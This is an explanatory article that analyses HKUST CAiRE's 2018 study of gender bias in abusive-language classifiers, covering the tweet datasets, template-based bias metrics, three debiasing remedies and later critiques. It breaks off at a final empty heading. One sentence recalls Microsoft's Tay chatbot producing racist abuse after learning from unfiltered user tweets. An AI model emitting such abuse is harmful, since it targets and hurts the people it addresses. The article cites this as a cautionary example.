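# HKUST CAiRE's research on gender bias in abusive language detection

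## How the lab came to study bias in abusive language detection

Abusive language detectors automatically identify texts, mostly social media posts, that contain insults, hate speech or sexist and racist remarks. Websites want them because people write far more posts than human moderators can read. But a detector can make systematic errors by treating an ordinary word for a group of people as a sign of abuse. Park, Shin and Fung (2018) studied one such error in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. Models trained on a widely used collection of sexist tweets rated harmless sentences about women as sexist. They measured this gender bias, tried three remedies and reported that these could reduce it by 90–98%.

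All three authors worked at the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE) of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). CAiRE brings together staff and students from the university's four schools to research AI, including its ethics and governance. Pascale Fung was the founding director and ran the centre from 2018 to 2024, according to her website. She remains a chair professor at HKUST and is now co-founder and chief research and innovation officer of AMI Labs, a Paris start-up. The AI researcher Yann LeCun raised $1.03 billion for the company, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Ji Ho Park was Fung's master's student. Jamin Shin took his bachelor's and master's degrees at HKUST and later led a language research team at the company Riiid, according to Underline's biography, *Jamin Shin*.

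### Training and scoring a classifier

A text classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, such as several thousand texts marked abusive or harmless. The model starts with arbitrary internal numbers and uses them to score how likely each text is to be abusive. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the next score will be closer to the label. After many passes over the data, the researchers test the model on labelled texts that they held back. Nobody gives the model a definition of abuse, and training favours any pattern that brings the scores closer to the labels. If most of the training texts that contain "women" are labelled "sexist", training favours giving that word a high weight.

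The model also needs words converted to numbers. The simplest method, the bag of words, treats every word in the vocabulary as a separate feature. It ignores word order and how words relate to each other. Neural classifiers usually start from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. An algorithm learns these numbers from the words that appear near each word in large texts. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers, so a classifier trained on examples containing "idiotic" can also recognize "moronic". One popular set of embeddings, word2vec, has 300 numbers for each word and was learned from 100 billion words of Google News.

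Suppose a test set holds 1,000 tweets, of which 200 are abusive. A classifier flags 150 of the abusive tweets and 40 of the 800 harmless ones. The 40 are false positives, and the false positive rate is 40/800, or 5%. The 50 abusive tweets it misses are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 50/200, or 25%. Researchers often report precision, the share of flagged tweets that are abusive (150/190, or 79%), and recall, the share of abusive tweets that the classifier flags (150/200, or 75%). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.77 here.

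All of these numbers depend on the threshold, the score above which a text gets flagged, but AUC does not. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random abusive text a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Like F1, AUC is calculated over all texts together, so you couldn't tell from either one whether all 40 false positives in the example were tweets that mention women.

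### From a cartoon agent to sexist tweets

Fung's group had run into abusive language some years before the bias paper, while building a virtual agent called Zara the Supergirl. Fung, Bertero and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Empathetic Human-Robot Interactions*, describe Zara as a cartoon figure on a screen that talked with a visitor for about five minutes, asked about things like the visitor's earliest memory or last holiday, and then guessed a personality type. Not everybody played along. From September to December 2015 the group recorded 184 responses, and about a quarter of the data contained some "challenge", meaning a reply that was hard to handle and held up the conversation. Most often people avoided the topic. Others asked for clarification, tested the system on purpose or wanted Zara to disclose something in return. (The paper gives the share as 24.62% of users in one place and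 24.61% of the data in another. No whole number of the 184 responses yields that percentage, while 16 users out of 65 would, so the figure probably counts people.)

Abuse was rare and mild. The examples in the paper are "get lost now" and "None of your business". If a user kept it up, Zara expressed concern about the user's stress level and then asked for an apology. Such remarks were far too few to train a classifier on, and the documented link to the bias work is Park's studies. His master's thesis, *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018), treats abusive language detection as a branch of emotion recognition, since anger and hatred provoke abuse. It also cites Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from users' tweets without any filter and soon produced racist abuse, as a warning that a large amount of conversation data is not enough.

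The first result of that line of work was a workshop paper, *One-step and Two-step Classification for Abusive Language Detection on Twitter* (Park and Fung, 2017). It compared sorting tweets directly into "sexist", "racist" and "none" with a two-step method, in which one classifier separates abusive from harmless tweets and a second then separates sexist from racist ones. The dataset had 18,350 tweets, of which 3,864 were sexist, 2,059 racist and 12,427 neither.

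Their own model, HybridCNN, is a convolutional neural network, a type of model that slides small windows along a text and looks for telling patterns in each. It reads every tweet twice. One channel takes the words as word2vec embeddings and uses windows of one, two and three words. The other takes the characters, in windows of three, four and five. For each pattern the network keeps only the strongest match anywhere in the tweet, joins the results of both channels into one list of numbers, and turns that list into a probability for each label. Park and Fung added the character channel because abusive tweets are full of misspellings and coinages such as "#feminazi", which a list of known words will miss. They compared it with simpler methods, among them logistic regression, which adds up one weight for each short run of characters in the tweet. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the three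 labels in proportion to their size:

| Method | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| Support vector machine | 0.793 | 0.803 |
| HybridCNN | 0.827 | 0.807 |

One-step HybridCNN scored highest, just ahead of two-step logistic regression. Splitting the task raised the simple methods' scores by one point each and lowered HybridCNN's by two. (Park and Fung write that logistic regression improved by more than 10 points, but their table shows a gain of one.) The gaps are small and there is no measure of how much the scores vary between runs, so the comparison is close to a tie.

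In the separate steps, almost every method told sexist from racist tweets well, with an F1 of about 0.95. Telling abusive from harmless tweets was harder, and the best F1 was 0.734. On the "sexist" label, one-step HybridCNN had a recall of 0.679 and a precision of 0.743, so it missed about a third of the sexist tweets, and about a quarter of the tweets it classified as sexist had a different label.

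Work on this dataset exposed the gender problem. Park writes in the thesis that the models were picking up accidental patterns in the training data (overfitting) and relying on words that matter little for recognising abuse. He says a sentence like "You are a good woman" was likely to be classified as sexist because of the word "woman". He gives no score for this example, so it is better read as the observation that prompted the study than as evidence of how large the problem was.

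Other researchers were already studying the same kind of fault. Lucas Dixon, chief scientist at Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google's parent company Alphabet, led the team whose definition and measures of "unintended bias" the 2018 paper adopts. The proceedings of *The First Workshop on Abusive Language Online* (2017), where Park and Fung presented their poster in Vancouver, list Dixon as a panellist in the morning and Fung as one in the late afternoon. There is no record of whether they discussed bias there. Two of the workshop's four organisers, Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, had created the main dataset that Park and Fung used.

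### Two collections of tweets

By one estimate, only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so labeling tweets at random can mean reading thousands of harmless ones to find a few abusive ones. The 2018 paper uses two datasets whose creators avoided this problem in very different ways.

The sexist-tweet dataset ("st" in the paper) began with Waseem and Hovy's keyword searches for slurs and terms that tend to accompany hate speech, described in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016). Their 17 search terms included "feminazi", "gamergate", "WomenAgainstFeminism" and "MKR", the tag of the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. They collected 136,052 tweets in two months and labelled 16,914 of them by hand: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. They used eleven criteria, drawn partly from critical race theory. A tweet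 counted as offensive if, for example, it used a sexist or racial slur, negatively stereotyped a minority, or defended xenophobia or sexism.

An outside annotator, a 25-year-old woman studying gender studies, then reviewed the labels. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But 85% of the disagreements were about sexism, and 98% of her changes moved a tweet to "neither". For example, she saw no sexism in "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR", which Waseem and Hovy had labelled sexist. Some of the tweets labelled sexist are therefore borderline remarks about women on a cooking show. Waseem and Hovy also listed the character fragments that best predicted the sexist label in their own classifier, including "wom", "girl" and "kat", which matches the name of a contestant. They presented these fragments as useful features, but the fragments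 were also signs of the fault that Park described two years later.

Park and Fung merged this collection with a smaller one that Waseem published alone, also in 2016. For the bias study, Park and colleagues say they removed the racist tweets and kept only the sexist ones as positives, which is hard to reconcile with the size they report, 18,000 tweets with 33% positive. By the counts in the 2017 paper, sexist and racist tweets together make up 32% of 18,350 tweets, and removing the racist ones would leave about 16,300, 24% of them positive. Either the reported figures describe the data before the removal or some racist tweets stayed in.

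Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues built the abusive-tweet dataset ("abt") in 2018 from a random sample of Twitter, using heuristics to raise the share of abuse. They chose the labels through several exploratory rounds, and crowd workers labelled the tweets. Of about 60,000 tweets, 59% were labelled "none", 22.5% "spam", 11% "abusive" and 7.5% "hateful". Park and colleagues merged the first two labels into a harmless class and the last two into an abusive class, which makes 18.5% of the dataset positive. These positives include all kinds of abuse, while those in the sexist-tweet dataset are supposed to be of one specific kind.

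The keyword method drew heavy criticism the year after the bias paper. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, counted how many tweets each account had contributed to Waseem and Hovy's collection. Two accounts, with 1,320 and 948 tweets, had produced more than 70% of the sexist ones, and a single account had produced 99% of the racist ones. Waseem and Hovy had reported, accurately, that 613 users wrote the sexist tweets, but that figure does not show this concentration. In the merged version that Park and Fung used, the same two accounts would still supply nearly three-fifths of the 3,864 sexist tweets. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising two people's style and favourite subjects. Testing on held-back tweets will not reveal this if the test set includes tweets by the same people.

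The topics are skewed too. Many of the tweets discuss whether women are fit to be football commentators, and the words most strongly tied to abuse in the dataset include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but at most 5% were. When they deleted 25 such topic words from the data, the F1 score fell from 80.5 to 74.7 (out of 100).

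They also offer a reason why a classifier would rely on words like these. In Founta's dataset, 76% of the abusive tweets contain at least one word from a lexicon of abusive terms. In Waseem and Hovy's, only 44% do, so for the rest the classifier has to use other cues, such as "woman" and "football", which are easy to find in the data. This makes it less likely that correcting for gender alone would make a classifier trained on these tweets reliable, because swapping male and female words in the training data leaves the football vocabulary and the habits of two prolific accounts unchanged.

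A tougher test is to train a classifier on one dataset and evaluate it on another. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets reached an F1 of only 60.9 on Founta's, against 87.3 for one trained and tested on Founta's. The classifier trained on Founta's data scored 64.8 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets but 84.7 on a large set of Wikipedia comments, which supports Park and colleagues' decision to treat Founta's as the sounder of their two datasets.

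Checking any of this against the original tweets has become difficult because Waseem and Hovy released only tweet IDs and labels, so deleted tweets are no longer available. Isobelle Clarke and Jack Grieve, whose paper is in the proceedings of *The First Workshop on Abusive Language Online*, could download only 2,818 of the 16,914 tweets by 2017, and 628 of those were sexist.

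## How the paper measured gender bias

Park and colleagues took their definition of bias, and most of their method, from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw. Dixon's team point out that every classifier is meant to be biased in one respect. A detector of toxic comments, for example, should give toxic comments higher scores than harmless ones, but its scores aren't meant to depend on which group a comment mentions. They say a classifier has unintended bias when it works better on texts with certain identity terms (neutral words that name a group of people, such as "woman" or "gay") than on texts with others.

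They distinguish this bias from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. For example, a classifier might give every comment containing "gay" a high score. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, its users can hardly discuss the subject. If moderators read high-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other people's comments are delayed.

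Dixon and colleagues had found the problem in their classifier, which they trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. It gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. To reduce the bias, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen because they contained the affected terms. This reduced the differences in false positive rate between terms by 29%, while AUC on ordinary comments stayed at about 0.96. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

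An ordinary test set reveals little about this kind of error, because researchers draw it from the same collection as the training data. Suppose 100 test tweets contain the word "women" and 80 of them are sexist. A classifier that flags all 100 gets 80 right, so relying on the word helps its score. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) argue more generally in *HateCheck* that held-back test data hide a detector's specific weaknesses and can make it look better than it is.

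### Sentences that differ in one word

Dixon and colleagues wrote their own test sentences. They inserted about 50 identity terms into toxic and harmless sentence templates, producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same templates, so if the classifier makes more mistakes with one term than with another, the term is the cause.

Park and colleagues used code released by Dixon's team to build test sentences, limiting the test to gender. Two of their templates combine an adjective with an identity term: "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" and "Being (identity term) is (adjective)". Another puts a verb before the term, and the shortest are "I am" or "I hate" followed by the term. The identity terms come in pairs such as man/woman and male/female. Some of the resulting sentences are stilted, like "Being woman is fun".

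For the other gaps, Park's thesis lists 28 offensive words and 27 harmless ones. The offensive words range from "filthy", "idiotic" and "rape" to much milder ones such as "bad", "absurd" and "annoying". The harmless words include "respect", "friendly" and "famous". The word used to fill the gap determines the sentence's label, so "You are a bad man" counts as abusive.

The result was 576 pairs of sentences, or 1,152 in all. The two sentences in a pair differ only in gender, so a good classifier should treat them alike. Park and colleagues aimed for a balance of harmless and abusive sentences, which would make about 288 of each per gender.

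### Equality differences

To turn the classifier's mistakes into a measure of bias, the paper uses two sums from Dixon and colleagues, the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED). FPR and FNR stand for the false positive and false negative rates over all template sentences, and the word in brackets marks the rate for one gender:

FPED = |FPR − FPR(male)| + |FPR − FPR(female)|

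FNED = |FNR − FNR(male)| + |FNR − FNR(female)|

If a classifier flags 55% of the 288 harmless sentences about women and 29% of the 288 about men, its overall false positive rate is 42%. Each gender's rate differs from the overall rate by 13 percentage points, so FPED is 0.13 + 0.13 = 0.26. Because the two groups are the same size, FPED equals the difference between the two genders' false positive rates. It would reach its maximum of 1 if the classifier flagged every harmless sentence about one gender and none about the other.

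Both sums need a threshold, and Park and colleagues, like Dixon's team, used the score at which the false positive rate equals the false negative rate. Dixon's team found that score on ordinary Wikipedia comments. Park and colleagues do not say whether they found it on tweets or on the templates. This could matter because a threshold chosen on tweets might lie below the scores of nearly all the template sentences. The classifier would then flag almost all of them, and the gap between the genders would shrink even if the scores still differed.

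### The measurements

Park and colleagues compared three kinds of neural network. The first was a convolutional neural network (CNN), the type behind HybridCNN. The second was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which processes a text word by word and updates a running summary of 512 numbers. The third was a GRU that processes the text in both directions and adds attention, a set of weights that lets a few words count more than the rest.

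Each of the three networks started from one of three sets of word embeddings: random numbers, word2vec, or fastText embeddings learned from Wikipedia. With two datasets, this made 18 combinations. The researchers chose each network's settings by its AUC on tweets, trained every combination ten times, and reported the averages but not how much the runs varied.

| Network | Embeddings | Sexist tweets: AUC on tweets | AUC on templates | FPED | FNED | Abusive tweets: AUC on templates | FPED |
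|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | random | 0.881 | 0.572 | 0.249 | 0.261 | 0.893 | 0.045 |
| CNN | fastText | 0.906 | 0.620 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.995 | 0.001 |
| CNN | word2vec | 0.906 | 0.635 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.999 | 0.021 |
| GRU | random | 0.854 | 0.536 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.850 | 0.010 |
| GRU | fastText | 0.887 | 0.661 | 0.284 | 0.312 | 0.997 | 0.018 |
| GRU | word2vec | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.254 | 0.301 | 0.997 | 0.037 |
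| GRU with attention | random | 0.868 | 0.586 | 0.219 | 0.236 | 0.914 | 0.039 |
| GRU with attention | fastText | 0.891 | 0.639 | 0.365 | 0.324 | 0.998 | 0.005 |
| GRU with attention | word2vec | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.306 | 0.315 | 0.999 | 0.026 |

Classifiers trained on the sexist tweets did well on held-out tweets but poorly on the templates, where their AUC was between 0.536 and 0.661. Their FPED ranged from 0.136 to 0.365, and Park and colleagues report that the bias was always towards female terms. The classifiers were therefore more likely to flag harmless sentences about women than about men. The same bias presumably made them miss more abusive sentences about men, which would explain why FNED is about as large as FPED.

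Classifiers trained on the abusive tweets had a template AUC of 0.850 to 0.999. Their FPED was at most 0.045 and their FNED at most 0.036. (The paper's text gives "at most 0.04" for both.)

Park and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. Female terms appear often in the sexist tweets, and the dataset has too few harmless tweets that contain them. They suggest that the abusive-tweet dataset is less biased because it is larger, has better balanced classes and was collected more systematically. By their own figures, however, its classes are less balanced, because it has a smaller share of positive examples.

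The researchers also blame pre-trained embeddings, which can carry gender stereotypes from the text they were trained on. On the sexist tweets, both fastText and word2vec gave a larger FPED than random embeddings in all three networks. On the abusive tweets, however, pre-trained embeddings gave a smaller FPED in four of the six comparisons.

Their last explanation is that a CNN and a GRU with attention can both let single words dominate the score, which helps them find telling words but also makes them rely on misleading ones. The plain GRU did have the lowest FPED with each set of embeddings. The GRU with attention scored 0.05 to 0.08 higher, but with word2vec the CNN scored only 0.009 higher, a difference of about three sentences out of 288. Nobody can tell whether a difference that small is real without knowing how much the runs varied.

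### Small gaps and low scores

A classifier that guesses at random flags sentences about men and women equally often, so its FPED and FNED are zero. Among the classifiers trained on sexist tweets, the three with random embeddings had the three lowest AUCs on the templates and the three lowest values of both FPED and FNED. The GRU with random embeddings came closest to guessing and had the lowest FPED and FNED.

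A classifier can have a low AUC and still show a large gap. One that flagged every sentence about women and none about men would have an AUC of 0.5 and an FPED of 1. The classifiers with random embeddings probably had a small gap because they had learned less about words in general, including gender words. Pre-trained embeddings may have widened the gap by helping the classifiers learn more from a skewed dataset, rather than by adding stereotypes. This is an inference from the published table, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but the possibility weakens the case against pre-trained embeddings.

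A perfect classifier also has no gap. The classifiers trained on abusive tweets with pre-trained embeddings have template AUCs of at least 0.995, so they make few errors that could differ by gender. Those with random embeddings have AUCs of 0.850 to 0.914, so they misjudge a fair number of sentences at any threshold, yet both of their gaps stay below 0.05. This is the paper's best evidence that the abusive-tweet dataset produces less gender bias.

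The template AUC is harder to interpret, because the templates and the sexist tweets define a positive differently. The templates label any insult as abusive, but the dataset's labels are supposed to mark only sexism. A classifier that had learned those labels perfectly should give "You are a stupid man" a low score, and the template test would count that as a miss. So the low AUCs are not necessarily evidence of gender bias. Classifiers trained on the abusive tweets do not have this problem, because the labels there cover insults of every kind.

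FNED has the same problem. The sexist-tweet dataset consists largely of remarks about women, so a classifier could rate "I hate women" above "I hate men" and still apply the labels correctly. The problem affects FPED least of the three measures, because "You are a friendly woman" is harmless under either definition. These points too are inferences from the test's design, and Park and colleagues do not discuss the mismatch.

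Dixon and colleagues had already warned that a low AUC over all the template sentences can have many causes. In their made-up example of comments about tall, average and short people, the AUC is 0.93 within each group but 0.79 over all the comments, because the classifier gives everything about short people higher scores. Separate AUCs for the male and female sentences would have shown whether the 2018 classifiers similarly gave one gender's sentences higher scores or failed to recognise general insults.

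### Criticism of the equality differences

Dixon and colleagues recognized from the start that their equality differences describe a classifier at only one threshold, whereas many users work with the scores directly, for example to sort comments. They proposed an alternative based on AUC, but later found it unreliable when the groups differ in their share of toxic comments.

Most of the same team then published new measures in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They cite Park and colleagues' work and object that an equality gap evaluates a model at only one threshold. One of their measures is the chance that a harmless text about a group gets a lower toxicity score than a toxic text that does not mention the group. They calculated it for the first version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity detector,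 using template sentences. For "homosexual" the result was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Among the sentences containing that word, the AUC was 0.98. The model could therefore tell toxic from harmless sentences within the group, but it scored the harmless ones far too high.

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), who reviewed 146 papers on bias for *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, also object that FPED and FNED add up differences without dividing by the number of groups. Both measures therefore grow as researchers test more groups. Dixon and colleagues report an FPED of 74.13 for their original classifier, which apparently sums over ten training runs as well as about 50 terms, so it isn't comparable with Park and colleagues' 0.263. The problem doesn't affect comparisons within the 2018 paper, because the number of groups is always two.

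Czarnowska and colleagues give other advice that does apply here, which is to report the results for each group, use at least one measure based on the scores themselves, and possibly add a significance test. Park and colleagues state the direction of the bias but not the separate rates for men and women, and they report no significance test.

The criticism has only partly changed practice. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) divides both sums by the number of groups, but *C2PO* (2025), on bias in large language models, and *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) use the original sums. *Where Detectors Fail* applies them to gaps between subject areas instead of groups of people.

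### Criticism and defence of templates

Template sentences are short, and researchers rarely explain why they chose one wording over another. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) name Park and colleagues among the users of such tests and examine how much the wording matters. For toxicity, they took five frames from Jigsaw's test set, four of which cover the frames in the 2018 paper, and wrote 43 variants with much the same meaning, such as "You can be described as a…" for "You are a…". They ran the originals and the variants through a language model trained on Wikipedia comments.

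Over all identity terms, FPED fell from 7.69 to 5.78 (about 25%), and FNED rose from 1.22 to 2.77 (about 127%). The researchers also tested gender bias in a model that classifies text as positive or negative. Of 40 reworded frames, 13 led to a different verdict from the original, and one of those reversed the direction of the bias.

Shifts of this size would not overturn the main comparison in the 2018 paper, because the smallest FPED on the sexist tweets is three times the largest on the abusive tweets, and most of the differences are far bigger. They could affect the finer comparisons more. For example, FPED differs by about 20% between the CNN with fastText and the CNN with word2vec, and a change of wording might produce or erase that difference.

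Naming a group in a test sentence can distort the result. People usually write "president" for a white president and mention race only when it differs from what they consider the norm. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, found that language models misread positive or neutral sentences with the word "White" as negative more often than the same sentences about other groups. They suspect that the models are reacting to the unusual phrasing and have no real bias against white people. They note that American texts treat gender similarly, since writers often state that somebody is female but leave "male" unsaid. If the same effect occurred in the 2018 templates, it would presumably raise the scores of the male sentences. Park and colleagues found the opposite, so the effect is unlikely to explain their result.

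The best defence of templates comes from Borkan and colleagues, who had people label 450,000 online comments for the groups they mention, then tested Perspective on both these comments and template sentences. Perspective showed more bias on the real comments, but the same groups fared worst in both tests. They conclude that simple artificial sentences are best at finding large errors tied to particular words. Park's "good woman" example is an error of that type, so the templates suited the question. However, they may understate how biased the classifiers would be on real tweets.

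Fixed wording also guards against mistaking differences between sentences for bias. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested large language models on hate speech and found that most of the differences in false positives between groups disappeared when every group appeared in identical sentences. The differences had come largely from reclaimed slurs, which the full test set included for only some groups.

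## What the three remedies did

Park and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in the classifiers trained on sexist tweets, since those trained on abusive tweets had little. One remedy changes the word embeddings, another changes the training tweets, and the third, fine-tuning, trains the classifier on the abusive tweets before the sexist ones. The team tested each remedy alone and in every combination except the pairing of debiased embeddings and fine-tuning. All the networks started with word2vec embeddings or a debiased version of them.

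### How each remedy works

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that word2vec embeddings contain gender stereotypes. Simple arithmetic on the embeddings produces the analogy in the title. The team generated 150 such analogies for "he" and "she". For 29 of them, at least five of ten crowd workers judged the analogy to be a stereotype.

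To remove the stereotypes, they look for a gender direction. Each embedding is a point in a space of 300 dimensions, so subtracting "he" from "she" gives a direction, and so does subtracting "man" from "woman". They took ten such pairs and calculated the single direction, g, that accounts for most of the variation in these differences. If a word should be neutral, like "nurse", they subtract the part of its embedding w that lies along g and rescale the rest to length 1:

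w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Bolukbasi's team then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that the two words differ only along the gender direction g. "Babysit" is then equally close to both. Words that have a gender by definition keep it, so a classifier can still tell "woman" from "man". Park and colleagues used the debiased embeddings that Bolukbasi's team had published.

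The word pairs for the gender swap come from research on coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. For *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) had five crowd workers mark each phrase as male, female or neither and rewrite the gendered phrases for the other gender. The team extracted rules from the answers, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". They also replaced names with codes, so that "John went to his house" could become "E1 went to her house". Park and colleagues used the word pairs but do not mention replacing names.

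A tweet keeps its label when its gendered words are swapped. Suppose 500 sexist tweets contain "women" and 50 others contain "men". Once the swapped copies are added to the data, each word appears in 550 sexist tweets. The two words also become equally common in the harmless tweets, so neither helps the classifier more than the other.

Park and colleagues proposed bias fine-tuning themselves. They trained a network on the abusive tweets, then replaced its output layer, the part that turns the network's internal numbers into probabilities. They continued training on the sexist tweets at a lower learning rate, which made each adjustment smaller. They hoped the larger dataset would keep the network from learning accidental patterns in the smaller one.

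### What happened to the gaps

The table gives FPED and then FNED for each network, with zero meaning equal treatment, and the AUC on the template sentences.

| Remedies | CNN: gaps | CNN: AUC | GRU: gaps | GRU: AUC | GRU with attention: gaps | GRU with attention: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 / 0.305 | 0.635 | 0.254 / 0.301 | 0.633 | 0.306 / 0.315 | 0.631 |
| Debiased embeddings | 0.337 / 0.333 | 0.627 | 0.270 / 0.274 | 0.658 | 0.330 / 0.291 | 0.656 |
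| Gender swap | 0.104 / 0.164 | 0.676 | 0.040 / 0.044 | 0.657 | 0.098 / 0.114 | 0.667 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.240 / 0.302 | 0.650 | 0.181 / 0.241 | 0.761 | 0.212 / 0.310 | 0.756 |
| Embeddings and swap | 0.096 / 0.157 | 0.647 | 0.027 / 0.006 | 0.667 | 0.059 / 0.067 | 0.689 |
| Swap and fine-tuning | 0.122 / 0.163 | 0.671 | 0.095 / 0.141 | 0.768 | 0.065 / 0.185 | 0.814 |
| All three | 0.095 / 0.135 | 0.703 | 0.059 / 0.081 | 0.854 | 0.030 / 0.055 | 0.912 |

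Debiased embeddings alone made FPED worse in all three networks, by 6% to 28%. FNED fell a little in the two GRUs and rose in the CNN. This is not very surprising, because the classifier learns from the tweets to associate "woman" with the sexist label, and the debiasing algorithm deliberately leaves "woman" and "man" distinct.

The same algorithm had worked well for coreference. After replacing the names, Zhao and colleagues tested a neural system on sentences that link pronouns to occupations. It scored 21.3 F1 points higher when the link fitted the stereotype (a female nurse, for example) than when it did not. Debiased embeddings reduced the difference to 7.9 points, and adding the gender swap reduced it to 1.1. The bias in that task was attached to occupation words, which the algorithm neutralises.

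Gender swap accounted for most of the bias reduction on abusive language. On its own, it cut FPED by 60% to 84% and FNED by 46% to 85%, while AUC on ordinary tweets fell by only about 0.01.

Fine-tuning alone cut FPED by just 9% to 31% but raised the template AUC by about 0.13 in the two GRUs and by 0.015 in the CNN. Some of that gain may have little to do with gender, because any insult counts as abusive in both the abusive tweets and the templates.

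With word2vec, the networks trained only on the abusive tweets had template AUCs of at least 0.997 and an FPED of at most 0.037. After the second round of training, on sexist tweets, the AUCs fell to between 0.650 and 0.761 and FPED rose to between 0.181 and 0.240. The second round undid most of the improvement from the first, and nearly all of it in the CNN.

Debiased embeddings did not help on their own, but they reduced both gaps every time Park and colleagues added them to a setting that already included gender swap. One possible reason is that debiasing leaves "man" and "woman" different only along the gender direction, and the swap then makes that direction useless for predicting the label. In ordinary word2vec, the two words also differ in other ways, partly because "man" has more meanings.

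Adding fine-tuning to gender swap widened the plain GRU's gaps. FPED rose from 0.040 to 0.095 and FNED from 0.044 to 0.141. This is odd because each kind of training left smaller gaps on its own. The plain GRU trained only on abusive tweets had gaps of 0.037 and 0.017. Park and colleagues do not comment on this or say whether they also applied gender swap to the abusive tweets.

### The 90–98% claim

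The abstract says the methods reduce gender bias "by 90-98%", and the conclusion says "up to 90-98%". The discussion of results gives 98% and 89%, both from a single setting, the plain GRU with debiased embeddings and gender swap. In that setting, FNED fell from 0.301 to 0.006 and FPED from 0.254 to 0.027. With roughly 288 harmless sentences per gender, the FPED change means the gap in false alarms between the genders shrank from about 73 to about 8. AUC on ordinary tweets fell from 0.887 to 0.873.

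These are large reductions, but the template AUC in this setting was still only 0.667, so the classifier treated men and women almost alike but was often wrong about both.

The GRU with attention and all three remedies arguably gave the best result. Its FPED fell by 90%, to 0.030, and its FNED by 83%, to 0.055. Its AUC rose from 0.631 to 0.912 on the templates but fell from 0.890 to 0.855 on ordinary tweets. The CNN's largest reductions were 64% in FPED and 56% in FNED.

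The headline result therefore comes from the best of 18 combinations of network and remedy, chosen on the same template sentences used to score it. A fairer summary is that every setting with gender swap cut FPED by 54% to 90% and FNED by 41% to 98%, while no other setting cut either gap by more than 31%.

How much the remedies reduce detection performance is also debatable. Park and colleagues report a loss of less than 4% on ordinary tweets and suggest that the remedies sometimes stop a model from using legitimate features. But relying on the word "women" improves a classifier's score on the skewed test tweets, so the drop in AUC probably overstates the real loss. Measuring by how much would require a less skewed set of real tweets.

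### Bias in embeddings and bias in classifiers

Later research suggests that the failure of debiased embeddings on their own was not a quirk of one dataset. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) asked whether bias in embeddings predicts bias in the systems built on them. They made embeddings more or less stereotyped and measured the result with WEAT, a test of whether, for example, male words lie closer to career words than female words do. They then trained a CNN on the abusive-tweet dataset with each set of embeddings and compared its performance on hate speech against men and against women, using 10,000 test tweets they had labelled by target.

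For hate speech detection in English, they found no overall relationship between the two kinds of bias. They had not tried Bolukbasi's algorithm, which they expected to make only a superficial difference because earlier work had found that it leaves each word with much the same neighbours.

WEAT's word lists concern careers, science and the arts, and it isn't clear why those associations should affect a hate speech detector. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the earlier study with word lists drawn from each task's test data, so that both measures would concern the same bias. They used 45 sets of embeddings, more than twice as many as the earlier study.

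The objection was right for coreference. The correlation between WEAT and the system's bias rose from close to zero with the old lists to between 0.83 and 0.91. For gender bias in hate speech detection, the correlations stayed between −0.14 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech, so the position of single words does little to predict how a detector will treat a whole tweet. This matches the contrast between Zhao's results and Park's, and makes debiased embeddings a poor first choice for abusive language detection.

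Research on large language models is more divided. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that a model's existing bias carries over when people steer it with instructions instead of training it further. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier studies and finds that the link between existing and later bias is weak in some studies of further training and stronger under prompting.

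### Does a swapped tweet keep its label?

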